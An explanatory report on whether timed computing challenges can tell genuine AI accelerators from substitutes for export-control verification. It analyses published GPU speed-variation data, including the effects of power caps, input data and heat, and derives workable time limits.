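# Can a timed test tell a genuine AI chip from a substitute? Setting a time limit that real chips meet and impostors miss

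## What the timed test has to tell apart

A timed hardware test checks what kind of chip is at the other end of a network connection. The verifier sends a computing task to the chip's operator, who runs it on the chip and sends back the answer. The verifier accepts the answer only if it is correct and arrives within a time limit. If the limit is set correctly, a working AI accelerator (a processor for the heavy arithmetic of machine learning, usually an Nvidia graphics processing unit, or GPU) meets it and weaker hardware does not.

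The main purpose of such a test is to enforce export controls. The US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have got around the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Once a chip has left the seller, officials have few ways of finding out where it runs, which has led to proposals for location checks.

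### The weak point of a signed reply

Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes a way to check a chip's location. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, exchanges a short message with the chip and measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a one-way trip of 3 milliseconds puts the chip at most 600 kilometres from the landmark. Brass and Aarne think that software alone could do this on existing chips, for less than $1 million over several years.

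Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 urged the government to explore location verification. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress since May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a mechanism for detecting diversion. In the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, a location ping is only one of about four permitted mechanisms, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Negotiations over including the bill in the annual defence act were continuing in mid-November. The industry's trade association has called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff privately told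 a sponsor of the bill that they could do it.

Besides measuring the delay, the landmark has to verify that the reply comes from the chip in question and not from another machine nearby. Brass and Aarne rely on a secret key inside the chip for this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's GPUs, describes how this works on current hardware. The GPU combines a secret fused into its circuits with measurements of its own firmware, derives a signing key from the result, and signs its report with that key. The verifier checks the signature against a chain of certificates.

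A valid signature shows only that the sender holds the key. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that an owner who managed to read the key could load it onto another chip elsewhere, and the landmarks would locate that chip instead. Brass and Aarne assume the key stays secret and leave its defence to other research. That assumption is not safe against a rich opponent. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, cite cheap, practical breaks of Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, the feature to which the signed reports belong, and note that Nvidia does not claim to defend against advanced physical attacks. Such breaks do not necessarily expose a signing key, but they are a reason to want a second line of evidence.

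Signing a message takes almost no computing power. If the key ever left the chip, a very cheap machine at the declared address could answer every ping while the accelerator ran somewhere else. A timed computing task would require that machine to do an accelerator's work in an accelerator's time. If only an equally good accelerator can do that, the smuggler gains nothing, because an equal chip has to stay behind for every one that leaves. If an old card or a handful of gaming cards can do it too, the test only adds a modest amount to the smuggler's costs.

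The problem also arises outside smuggling. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) starts with customers who rent a GPU by the hour and must trust the provider about which model they are getting.

### One round of the challenge

Timing a computation to learn about a remote machine is an older idea than AI governance. *SAGE* (2022) describes earlier schemes in which an untrusted computer ran a function that calculated a checksum of its own code, and a trusted verifier checked both the checksum and the time it took. Tampering was supposed to produce either a wrong checksum or a late one.

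Monfared and colleagues use the same logic on GPUs. In one round, the verifier draws a fresh random number, starts a clock and sends the number to the operator. The chip expands the number into a large task, such as multiplying two big matrices. It does the task, condenses the result into a short hash and returns the hash. If any part of the result changes, the hash changes completely. The verifier stops the clock, checks the answer, subtracts an allowance for network delay from the measured time and compares the difference with the time limit. Monfared and colleagues average over many rounds because they want to measure how much of a chip's capacity is working on the task. A verifier who wants to identify the hardware can make the same comparison.

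The random number is there to stop anyone preparing the answer in advance. It is also short, so sending it takes little time even though the task it produces is huge. The verifier times the test on its own clock, so it does not have to trust any speed the remote machine reports.

The correctness check needs some thought, since a verifier who had to repeat the whole computation would need an accelerator too. For matrix multiplication there is a well-known shortcut, Freivalds' algorithm, which Monfared and colleagues use. Say the chip claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. The verifier picks a random vector v of zeros and ones, computes B × v, multiplies the result by A, and compares it with C × v. That takes about 3n² multiplications, where the ordinary method for the full product takes n³. A wrong C survives one such trial with a probability of at most one half,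 so the five trials that Monfared and colleagues ran leave at most 1 chance in 32, and twenty would leave about one in a million. For n = 10,000, five trials cost some 1.5 billion multiplications against a trillion for the chip. (Accelerators round their results, so in practice the verifier has to compare within a small tolerance.)

The shortcut requires the matrix C itself, which is far too large to send within a tight time limit. The operator can instead send the digest within the limit and C afterwards. The verifier picks v only after the digest arrives, when it is too late for the operator to alter C.

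If the verifier tested chips one after another, a single accelerator with a hundred stolen keys could answer for a hundred missing chips. To guard against this, the verifier can challenge all the registered chips at a site at the same time. As long as each task occupies a whole chip, an accelerator that answers for two chips needs about twice the time.

### What a challenge can measure

A task takes as long as its scarcest resource dictates, and different tasks run short of different things. Four resources matter here.

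The most obvious property to test is arithmetic rate, the number of multiplications and additions a chip completes per second. Large matrix products test it well because they use the tensor cores, the circuits that give an AI accelerator most of its speed advantage over an ordinary processor. They also resemble the chip's normal work. Monfared and colleagues cite figures showing that matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models.

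Memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can move to and from its own memory per second. It almost entirely determines the speed of a task that reads a lot of data and does little calculation on each piece. Monfared and colleagues use Argon2, a hash function designed to need a lot of memory so that password crackers could not run it cheaply on special hardware.

Too little memory tends to cause a sharp jump in response time rather than a gradual rise. The verifier first has the operator store a large block of random, incompressible data in the chip's memory. Later, at a moment the operator cannot predict, the verifier sends a challenge that requires scattered reads from all over the block. A chip that holds the data answers quickly. A chip that keeps the data elsewhere has to fetch it over the link to the host computer, which adds roughly S/B seconds for S gigabytes over a link of B gigabytes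 per second. For example, fetching 60 gigabytes over a link that carries 60 gigabytes per second takes about one second, while an accelerator that reads its own memory at 3,000 gigabytes per second reads the same data in about 0.02 seconds.

A timed test could also measure the delay of a single memory read. If each read depends on the result of the one before, the chip cannot overlap them, and its parallel hardware sits idle. On a B200, one of Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs, Alpay and Alpay measured 278 clock cycles for a read within one half of the chip and 308 for a read across to the other half. This delay is a poor basis for catching substitutes, because accelerators are slow at such reads and a desktop computer would pass the test more easily than the genuine chip. In the tests in *PoSME* (2026), GPUs took 14 to 19 times as long over such a chain of reads as the ordinary processor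 in the same machine.

So it makes no sense to ask how fast a substitute is in general. The question is how fast it is on this challenge.

### Two errors and the room between them

The verifier can make two kinds of error. A false rejection occurs when a genuine chip misses the time limit. A false acceptance occurs when an impostor, meaning any other hardware, single or pooled, meets it. Raising the limit produces fewer false rejections and more false acceptances, and lowering it does the reverse. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, a false rejection rate of one in a thousand means about ten false alarms in every round. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts become an operational problem in clusters of that size.

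Whether any limit can keep both errors low depends on two ratios. Take the median time of genuine chips on the challenge as the unit. The slow-tail factor, s, is the time of the slowest genuine chip that the verifier wants to pass, divided by that median. The impostor ratio, r, is the time of the fastest impostor on the same challenge, divided by the same median. A time limit L, also in units of the median, does its job if

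s ≤ L < r.

Such an L exists only if r is larger than s. The difference r − s is the timing margin.

Suppose the median genuine chip takes one second, the slowest one worth passing takes 1.10 seconds, and the best impostor takes 1.40. Then s = 1.10, r = 1.40, and the margin is 0.30. A limit of 1.25 seconds passes the genuine chips and stops the impostor, with some slack on either side for a slow network. If the slowest genuine chip instead takes 1.50 seconds and the impostor still takes 1.40, the margin is −0.10 and no limit works. A limit of 1.50 seconds lets the impostor pass, and any limit below 1.40 fails the slow genuine chips as well as the impostor.

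In this example, the test failed the second time because the genuine chips varied more in speed, even though the impostor was no faster. Comparing only the headline speeds of two products can hide this problem. The time limit has to allow for the slowest genuine chips, so a substitute that is 40% slower than the typical genuine chip may still pass.

The value of s also depends on how rare a slow chip the verifier wants to pass. The slowest genuine chip in a hundred thousand may be much slower than the slowest in a hundred. The verifier can be less sure of r, because it depends on hardware the verifier has never seen. If r comes from testing three likely substitutes, it is only an upper bound on the true value, because a fourth could be faster.

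### Why a faster chip always passes

Adding a minimum time to the test would not exclude faster chips, because their operators can wait before answering. Distance checks have the same limitation. Alpay and Alpay call round-trip time "one-sided evidence", since a host can add delay but cannot make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows.

A correct answer within the limit therefore supports only the conclusion that the hardware is at least this capable on this task. A newer chip that is faster than the genuine model has r below 1, so no time limit that the genuine chip can meet will exclude it. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who rents a GPU and secretly gets a better one loses little. A smuggler who leaves a better accelerator at the declared address in order to move a worse one loses by the swap, unless the chip that is better at the verifier's task is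 cheaper.

We can conclude even less from a late answer, because the chip may be an impostor or a genuine chip that is busy. When Monfared and colleagues ran their hashing task on an Nvidia T4 that was also running a language model, answers came later, and the larger of the two models they tried caused longer delays.

The timed challenge also cannot replace the ping. With a median of one second and a limit of 1.30 seconds, a chip that needs exactly one second has 300 milliseconds to spare, enough for a signal in fibre to travel 30,000 kilometres and back. The challenge gives evidence about what hardware answered, but only the signed ping, with its limit of a few milliseconds, gives evidence about location. The verifier needs another reason to believe that both replies came from the same machine. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge the general problem that a host might forward a challenge to a machine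 elsewhere and pass on its reply.

Alpay and Alpay's remedy is to use a detailed map of read delays inside the chip as a fingerprint. The maps differ between models. An older V100 showed no internal division, while an H200 split into two groups of 66 processing units and a B200 into two groups of 74. But differences of about 30 clock cycles are too small to time from the far side of a network. The remote machine has to measure and report them, and an operator who controls the machine may control the report. Alpay and Alpay claim the full check only for "cooperative hosts".

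Monfared and colleagues try another method that could, in principle, exclude a faster chip of a different model. GPU models round slightly differently because their software libraries add the same numbers in different orders. The pattern of rounding errors is stable within a model, and Monfared and colleagues mix it into the challenge so that the wrong model gives a wrong answer. They do not regard this as a secure binding, and it cannot distinguish two chips of the same model. Other hardware could also imitate the rounding in software, which would slow a faster impostor down, but not necessarily enough to make it miss the time limit.

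## Measuring how much chips of the same model differ

Two working chips of the same model can differ in speed by several percent, so the time limit has to allow for the slower one. Published measurements of the difference range from about 1% to 38%. Much of this range comes from differences in what each group timed, where the chips were located, and whether the group included the slowest chips.

### Why chips with the same name run at different speeds

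A modern accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, and no factory makes two chips exactly alike. *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) notes that chips of the same model vary in the highest clock frequency they can reach and in leakage, the current that wastes power by flowing through transistors even when they are off.

Makers handle this variation by binning, which means testing finished chips and sorting them by quality into products. Nvidia's H100, for instance, has 144 processing units on the silicon, but Nvidia enables only 132 in the main version and 114 in the PCIe version, a card that plugs into an ordinary server slot. This lets Nvidia sell chips that have a few faulty units. But binning only sets a minimum for each product, so a chip that barely qualified is sold under the same name as one that qualified easily.

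The remaining differences affect speed mainly through the power limit. To a good approximation, a chip's power draw is

P = P_leak + k × V² × f,

where P_leak is the power lost to leakage, V is the voltage, f is the clock frequency, and k depends on the chip's design and the task. When P reaches the limit, the chip's power controller lowers the clock (throttling). A leaky chip reaches the limit sooner, so its clock settles lower.

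Suppose the limit is 300 watts, and one chip leaks 40 watts while another leaks 60. The first has 260 watts left for computing and the second has 240. At equal voltage, the first can run its clock 260/240 = 1.08 times as fast. (In practice the controller lowers the voltage along with the clock, which saves extra power and narrows the gap.)

*Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) records this happening on two Nvidia V100s, a data-centre GPU from 2017 with a 300-watt limit. As each chip multiplied large matrices, its clock speed climbed until the power draw passed the limit, and then the controller lowered it. One chip settled at a median of 1,327 MHz and the other at 1,440 MHz. Both were at 44°C and drew almost the same power, but one took 8% longer.

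### How large the spread is when one operator runs the chips

That pair of chips comes from the founding study of the subject. Sinha and colleagues, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested more than 90% of the GPUs in five large American research clusters and collected over 18,800 hours of data. The biggest cluster, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 V100s. The other four had between 216 and 416 GPUs each. Two of those also used V100s, one used Nvidia's RTX 5000, and one used AMD's MI60. Of the five clusters, two used air cooling, two water, and one mineral oil.

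The main test multiplied two matrices with about 25,000 rows and columns each, which took a V100 between two and three seconds. The spread in running time was 9% on two of the V100 clusters, 8% on Summit, 7% on the AMD cluster and 5% on the RTX 5000s. Sinha and colleagues summarise this as 7–9%.

To measure spread, they take the range between the first and third quartiles of the chips' running times, which contains the middle half of the chips. They extend this range on each side by one and a half times its width, then divide the total width by the median time. The extended range is always four times as wide as the original, so a spread of 8% means that the middle half of the chips have running times within 2% of each other. If the times follow a bell curve, the extended range covers 99.3% of the chips.

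The spread figure excludes outliers, which are any chips outside the range. That is sensible for describing a typical cluster, but a verifier also needs to know about the slow outliers, because they are the genuine chips most likely to miss a time limit. In the matrix test, the slowest took up to 1.5 times as long as the median chip.

Some of these outliers were probably slow because of a fault rather than normal variation between chips. Two GPUs in the oil-cooled cluster ran more than a second late while drawing 59 watts less than the median, and the administrators flagged the cabinet's oil-circulation pump for investigation. In the AMD cluster, one node drew only 165 watts against a limit of 300, and other nodes that ran just as hot did not slow down in the same way.

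Among the healthy V100s, differences in clock frequency explain nearly all of the variation in matrix multiplication time. The correlation between clock frequency and running time was between −0.97 and −0.99 on the three V100 clusters. Temperature mattered much less; its correlation with running time was 0.46 on the air-cooled V100 cluster and 0.04 on one of the water-cooled ones. Water cooling made temperatures more even but left the spread in speed about the same, which suggests that most of the 7–9% spread comes from the chips themselves and would remain if they were moved to another building.

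Newer chips vary by similar amounts, though their largest spreads are wider. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) timed matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 GPUs in Meta's data centres, covering the V100 and its successors, the A100, H100 and H200. For each multiplication, it compared the median times of between 2,944 and 6,808 chips, so that brief slowdowns would not count. The spread across chips ranged from 1.64% to 14.04%, depending on the hardware and the task. On the A100s, most runs showed clock differences of 500 MHz, which went with a 140-watt difference in power draw.

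Ujeniya and colleagues found less variation, at most 5% between components of the same specification. This is probably close to what a careful operator can achieve with healthy hardware. They run a weekly health check on three clusters at the computing centre in Erlangen, with a separate benchmark for each component, such as the processor, the GPU or the memory. The benchmark programs stay fixed, so a change in the result must come from the machine or its system software.

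By contrast, Wawdhane, Kumar and Das (2026), in *GEM*, found a large spread on Nvidia's L40, a cheaper data-centre card. They had 128 L40s generate text with a 7-billion-parameter language model and measured their output per second. The fastest card was 10.8% above the average and the slowest 13.23% below it, so the fastest produced 27.7% more than the slowest (1.108 divided by 0.8677). Even among eight cards in the same server, the gap reached 7.7% over a week.

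Wawdhane and colleagues also compared three makes of accelerator by the time each took per unit of output. Amazon's Trainium had the narrowest spread, at 1.44%, and the L40 had the widest, at 15.86%, with AMD's MI300X in between. Some designs may be more uniform than others. *Lit Silicon* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025), a study of how uneven heat slows some GPUs in a group, notes that specialised accelerators can be more deterministic than GPUs.

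But the test conditions differed between platforms. The three ran different language models, and the Trainium chips handled 32 requests at a time while the other two handled 128. In the same appendix, Wawdhane and colleagues show that larger batches widen the gap between L40s because they push each card closer to its heat limit. The Trainium figure is encouraging for a verifier who has to test Trainium chips, but the spread could well be larger under a heavier load.

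### Why the choice of task changes the spread

How much chips differ depends on the program they run, as well as on batch size. On the air-cooled V100 cluster, Sinha and colleagues ran several programs besides matrix multiplication. Training the image-recognition network ResNet-50 on four GPUs at a time gave a spread of 22%, the largest in the study, and the slowest case took 3.5 times as long as the median. The spread was 8% for training BERT, an early language model, and 1% for PageRank, an algorithm that ranks the nodes of a network by their links.

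PageRank's speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, so a chip whose arithmetic clock is 8% lower runs it almost as fast, which explains its figure. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) similarly concludes from the Wisconsin data that the more calculation a program does, the more the power controller makes chips differ.

ResNet-50 doesn't fit that lesson as well. Most of the chips ran it at their maximum clock of 1,530 MHz, and the correlation between clock and running time was −0.01. Some of the slowest chips drew as little as 76 watts. A V100 that runs at full clock on a quarter of its power limit is probably waiting for something, such as data from the host computer or the other three GPUs in its group. When Sinha and colleagues trained the network on one GPU at a time, the spread fell from 22% to 14%. The 22% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much the chips themselves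 differ, and a challenge that runs entirely inside one chip should avoid much of that spread.

Tasks that span many machines add even more variation. In *The Case of the Elusive Application Performance on Production GPU Supercomputers*, Wei, Pradeep and Bhatele repeatedly ran the same programs over four months on 64 nodes of two supercomputers, Perlmutter (A100s) and Frontier (AMD MI250Xs). Training a small language model on Perlmutter took up to 1.4 times its best time. A climate-analysis network on Frontier took up to 2.6 times its best, and occasional runs of some programs reached 3.2 times. These times include the effect of traffic on a network shared with other users' jobs, so they don't show how much A100s or MI250Xs differ from one another. They are still a good reason not to spread a challenge over many nodes.

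### Rented chips and the 38% gap

All of these studies looked at a few sites where one organisation ran the hardware. A 2026 study by researchers at William & Mary, the Jefferson Lab and the company Silicon Data, which IEEE Spectrum reported, used a much more varied sample of 6,800 benchmark runs on 3,500 GPUs from 11 cloud providers. Arithmetic speed differed by up to 34.5% among 259 H100 PCIe cards, and memory bandwidth differed by up to 38% among 253 H200s.

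Silicon Data has a commercial interest in finding that rented GPUs vary a lot, because customers who believe this have more reason to pay for SiliconMark, the benchmark that the company sells and that the study used. GamesBeat's *Silicon Data unveils SiliconMark benchmark tool for rented decentralized GPUs* compares the product to Carfax, which checks the history of used cars. The company's interest is a reason to look closely at the most striking measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong.

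The arithmetic figure is high partly because "up to 34.5%" describes the extremes, including the outliers that the Wisconsin measure drops. With outliers included, some chips in the Wisconsin matrix test also took 1.5 times as long as the median. Another possible reason is that the PCIe version of the H100 is especially prone to variation, since it runs the same silicon on about half the power of the main version. When Sinha and colleagues lowered the power limit on their own test chips, the spread stayed the same or grew.

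The memory figure is harder to reconcile with the earlier work, which found a spread of 1% on a memory-bound task. The discrepancy could come from the chips, the cooling, how the cloud providers set up their machines, or the benchmark.

Differences between healthy chips seem unlikely to produce a 38% gap in memory bandwidth. Nvidia rates the H200's memory at 4,800 gigabytes per second. A card 38% below that would manage about 3,000, which is less than the older H100. Binning is meant to keep such a card from being sold as an H200. One could still pass by mistake or develop a fault later, but it would be defective and little guide to the rest.

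Cooling is not a convincing explanation either. On the air-cooled V100 cluster, temperatures differed by more than 30°C, but PageRank varied by only 1%. The V100 is old and uses a different generation of memory, so this evidence is not conclusive, but heat would have to affect the H200 far more to account for 38%.

The benchmarks differ in ways that matter. PageRank reads from scattered parts of a large network in memory, so its speed may depend partly on the delay of each read, while a bandwidth benchmark moves as much data as possible. The 1% also leaves out outliers, but the 38% is the gap between extremes, so a single bad card out of 253 could produce the whole 38% without changing the Wisconsin measure.

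In the cloud, a chip can also be slowed by things outside it. Wawdhane and colleagues list several, including the operating system's scheduling, competition for the link to the host computer, and the virtualisation software that lets several customers share a machine. Some providers also divide one GPU among customers, and *Lit Silicon* notes that partitions using the same resources can introduce further variation.

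An earlier account of SiliconMark results supports this explanation. SiliconANGLE's *Seeking the Holy Grail* (2026) describes more than a thousand runs in which identical accelerators performed very differently depending on the system around them. Variation ranged from hardly any at some providers to a lot at others. If luck in manufacturing were the main cause, providers with a few hundred chips each should have similar spreads, because they would all draw from the same supply. The article reads like promotion for the cloud company Lambda, whose greater variability it presents as a strength, so its conclusions deserve some suspicion, but the difference between providers is still informative.

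Nvidia says it routinely finds similar differences between entire clusters, with partners' clusters training models 8% to 12% more slowly than its own reference design on identical systems and the same workload. The gap is consistently in one direction, which points to how the partners set up their machines. Bad luck with chips could also contribute, because a synchronised training run moves at the pace of its slowest chips, but two large clusters should contain about equally slow chips.

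Most of the 38% spread probably comes from cloud configuration, with perhaps a few faulty cards among the slowest. An easy test would be to move a slow H200 into a server where other H200s are fast and time it again. If configuration is the cause, a verifier can reduce the spread by setting rules for how operators run the challenge. If the cards themselves are slow, the time limit has to be long enough for them to pass.

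### Whether the same chips stay slow

A consistently slow chip is easier to deal with than one whose speed varies from day to day, because the verifier can learn what speed to expect. Most of the evidence suggests that slow chips stay slow.

Sinha and colleagues repeated their matrix test on the same chips over several weeks. A typical V100 varied by 0.44% between runs on the air-cooled cluster and by 0.12% on Summit, far less than the 8–9% between chips. The results held across days of the week and times of day. Of the ten worst chips in the matrix test on the air-cooled cluster, eight were also outliers in ResNet-50 training. Wawdhane and colleagues found that the same L40s in a server were slowest and fastest at every batch size they tried. Ujeniya and colleagues report variation of at most 1% within a single component.

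The AMD cluster is an exception, which Sinha and colleagues discuss only briefly. A typical MI60 there varied by 6.06% between runs, almost as much as the 7% spread between chips. On that cluster, one slow result is weak evidence that the chip will be slow next time. Golden and colleagues also found variation over time, of between 0.98% and 6.46%, when they ran each of several matrix multiplications 1,000 times on one representative GPU. Heat was the main cause of the clock changes during these runs. According to the chip's own records, a temperature limit was the reason 76% of the time.

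Some evidence suggests that chips differ in more than overall speed. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) tested a function that takes about 2.9 seconds and returns a list of numbers characteristic of the chip. The function ran on 24 rented H200s, ten times per chip for each of two starting values. Results from the same chip were generally more similar to each other than to results from other chips, although a chip occasionally gave a result very different from its others.

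*AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* says a cluster needs profiling only once, because a GPU's variability is consistent over time. That seems too strong for a verifier. The repeated tests on Summit lasted eight weeks and those on the L40 server lasted one, while data-centre chips stay in service for years. Some chips are also slow because of where they sit. If an administrator repairs a pump or moves a card to a cooler slot, the chip may speed up, and its recorded time would then be too generous. The paper also warns that variability is growing as transistors shrink, so the V100 figures may understate the problem for future models.

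### From a percentage to a slow-tail factor

The slow-tail factor s is a ratio of times, but many of these studies report differences in speed, which have to be converted. The time for a fixed task is the amount of work divided by the speed, so a chip that is a fraction p slower than another takes 1/(1 − p) times as long. A card 34.5% slower than the fastest card therefore takes 1/0.655 = 1.53 times as long, and a card 38% slower takes 1.61 times as long.

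If the 34.5% means that the fastest card is 34.5% faster than the slowest, the ratio of their times is only 1.345. For the 38%, it is 1.38. The choice of baseline matters a lot for spreads this large, but hardly matters for a spread of 2%.

Both ratios compare the slowest chip with the fastest, whereas s compares it with the median chip. If most of the H100 cards were nearly as fast as the best one, s would be close to 1.53. If the median speed were halfway between the extremes, s would be 1.26 if the percentage is relative to the fastest card's speed and 1.17 if it is relative to the slowest card's.

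The Wisconsin spreads are already in units of time. If half of the range lies on the slow side of the median, a spread of 8% gives s = 1.04. For the L40s, the slowest card ran at 0.8677 times the average speed, which gives s = 1/0.8677 = 1.15, assuming that the average and the median are close.

| Measurement | Reported difference | Implied slow-tail factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, matrix multiplication | 7–9%, without outliers | about 1.04; up to 1.5 with outliers |
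| Sinha and colleagues, ResNet-50 on four GPUs | 22%, without outliers | 1.11; up to 3.5 with outliers |
| Sinha and colleagues, PageRank | 1%, without outliers | about 1.005 |
| Golden and colleagues, matrix multiplication | 1.64–14.04% | 1.01–1.07 if the range is even around the median; at most 1.14 if it all lies on the slow side |
| Ujeniya and colleagues, single components | up to 5% | 1.03–1.05 |
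| Wawdhane and colleagues, 128 L40s | slowest 13.23% below average | 1.15 |
| Wawdhane and colleagues, Trainium | 1.44% | about 1.01 |
| Silicon Data study, H100 PCIe arithmetic | up to 34.5% | 1.17–1.53 |
| Silicon Data study, H200 memory bandwidth | up to 38% | 1.19–1.61 |

For healthy chips under one operator, a slow-tail factor between about 1.05 and 1.15 is realistic for a task that runs inside a single chip. Fleet size makes little difference as long as the chips are healthy. When Sinha and colleagues extrapolated from their 416-chip cluster to one the size of Summit, assuming a bell curve, the predicted spread rose only from 9% to 9.4%. Faulty, overheated and badly configured chips push the factor towards 1.5.

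## Fixing the test conditions: power, heat, clocks and software

A slow-tail factor between 1.05 and 1.15 assumes that every chip runs under the same conditions. But one operator might lower the power limit to save electricity, and another might have poor cooling, and either would make a genuine chip run slowly. Unless the verifier fixes these conditions, the time limit has to allow for the worst combination of them.

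The verifier can fix a setting by a rule or by the design of the challenge, record it and judge the answer accordingly, or allow for it in the time limit. A rule requires the least extra time in the limit. The verifier usually can't check remotely whether the operator follows it, but with a genuine chip this hardly matters, because breaking the rule only makes the operator's own chip more likely to fail. Recording is riskier because an impostor's operator can declare any setting that earns a longer time limit.

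### Power caps

Nvidia's H100 and H200 have a standard limit of 700 watts, but operators can lower it and often have good reason to. In *Green 500*, Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026) tested an H100 cluster at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. A cap of 450 watts cut the energy for a large calculation by 20% and the speed by only 11%.

The most detailed measurements come from the computing centre in Erlangen. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, tested 16 H100s and 16 H200s at power caps from 200 to 700 watts, in steps of 100. They ran each benchmark 50 times per chip at every cap, for at least ten minutes each time. One benchmark multiplied square matrices with 32,768 rows in double precision (64-bit numbers). The other measured memory bandwidth by streaming 80 gigabytes of data through the chip with very little arithmetic.

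Matrix multiplication used all the power that each cap allowed. Its speed rose steeply between 200 and 400 watts, then by about 10% per 100 watts from 500 to 700. A chip capped at 500 watts therefore takes about 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times as long as one capped at 700 watts. That difference is larger than the usual variation between healthy chips in one cluster with the same settings. Clock speeds also became less stable at 300 watts and below.

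Power caps reduced memory bandwidth much less. The memory clock stayed the same at every cap, and the H100 kept its full bandwidth even at 200 watts. The H200 lost some bandwidth at 300 watts and below because its faster memory draws up to about 220 watts, compared with 120 for the H100. Under a 200-watt cap, the H200's arithmetic circuits dropped to their lowest clock speed, 345 MHz, but the card still drew about 250 watts.

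The H100 result may not hold for every version of the card. The Erlangen cards have 94 gigabytes of memory, which moves 2,410 gigabytes per second. *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) lists another version, the H100 NVL, at 3,938 gigabytes per second, and faster memory probably needs more power.

The power that memory uses also affects arithmetic speed. The H200 and H100 have the same peak arithmetic rate, but at the same power cap the H200 multiplied matrices slightly more slowly because its memory left less power for the rest of the chip. A verifier who based the H200's time limit on the H100's times would set it slightly too short.

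These results also bear on the 38% gap in memory bandwidth among rented H200s. In *ClusterBench*, Ujeniya and colleagues ran the same streaming test on 160 A100s over several months and found almost no variation. On other models, including the H200, the variation was less than 0.05%. This makes it even less likely that the chips themselves cause the gap. A very low power cap at some cloud providers could explain part of it.

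Power caps slowed the H100 less at EPFL than in Erlangen, on the same version of the chip. The EPFL benchmark solved one large system of linear equations on 320 chips. It took 1.02 times as long with a 500-watt cap as at 700 watts, and 1.35 times as long with a 350-watt cap. In a second campaign a year later, a 450-watt cap made it take 1.12 times as long. Some of the difference from Erlangen probably arises because the chips spent part of the run exchanging data, which a lower clock barely slows. Faulty cooling also seems to have slowed the first 700-watt run, which would make the caps' effect look smaller than it was. A challenge that runs inside one chip is closer to the Erlangen matrix test, so that test's factor of 1.21 is the safer estimate for a 500-watt cap.

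The simplest remedy is to require operators to restore the maker's power limit during the test, which takes one software command. Some sites may be unable to supply full power to all their chips at once, which is a problem if the verifier challenges the whole site together. The verifier could let such a site declare a power cap of no less than perhaps 500 watts, and judge its chips against times measured at that cap. But a 21% longer time limit would also give an impostor 21% more time, so the verifier should first ask for evidence about the site's power supply.

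### The numbers inside the matrices

A chip's power draw also depends on the data it processes. Transistors use energy when they switch, and random data makes more of them switch at each step than constant data does. Ujeniya and colleagues saw power differ by up to 100 watts between the two. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) reports that for some matrix layouts, power rises quickly once more than about 6% of the entries are random.

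Extra power slows a chip only if the chip is at its power limit. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies of the A100. In one, random numbers raised average power by 67%, to near the chip's limit, and speed fell by about 4%. The other used a matrix size that avoided consistent throttling, and the running time stayed the same even though power varied by almost 40% with the data.

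Tao and colleagues found a larger effect on Nvidia's B300, a 2025 data-centre GPU. A large matrix multiplication took 24.7 milliseconds with normally distributed random numbers and 19.4 with zeros. A grouped multiplication, which computes eight separate products in one operation, took 31.1 milliseconds with random numbers and 18.9 with zeros. They timed only five calls per case and did not record power or clock speed, so throttling is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

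A challenge will always be at the slow end of this range, because the verifier's random number expands into random matrices and the operator can't substitute data that runs faster without changing the answer. If a verifier calibrated the test by timing B300s on matrices full of zeros, the expected time would be too short by a factor of 24.7/19.4 = 1.27, and healthy chips would fail. Uniformly distributed numbers also took 4% longer than normally distributed ones in the ordinary multiplication, so the verifier should choose one distribution and use it for calibration and for every challenge.

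The test should fix the shape of the task just as carefully. In a separate test, Tao and colleagues made the grouped products eight times as large. The median clock fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz as the chips ran into their power limit, and the rate of arithmetic fell by 15%.

### Heat and the length of the run

A chip can reach its power limit almost at once, but heat takes longer to build up. In thermal throttling, as *ETCInfer* (2026) describes it, the chip produces heat faster than the cooling removes it, and its temperature rises until its controller lowers the voltage and clock speed. A warmer chip also leaks more current, so it has less power left for computing even before it reaches the temperature limit.

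A chip's speed therefore changes during a run. At the start, the clock may still be rising from its idle level. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026) reports a rise from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz within one session. Later, heat slows the clock. In *Energy-Efficient Multimodal Inference Serving with Tri-serve* (2026), the clock fell from about 1,300 to 1,000 MHz during one compute-heavy phase of running an AI model. In 240-second tests, compute-heavy programs lost between 400 and 800 MHz. A time limit based on short bursts could be much too tight for a ten-minute challenge.

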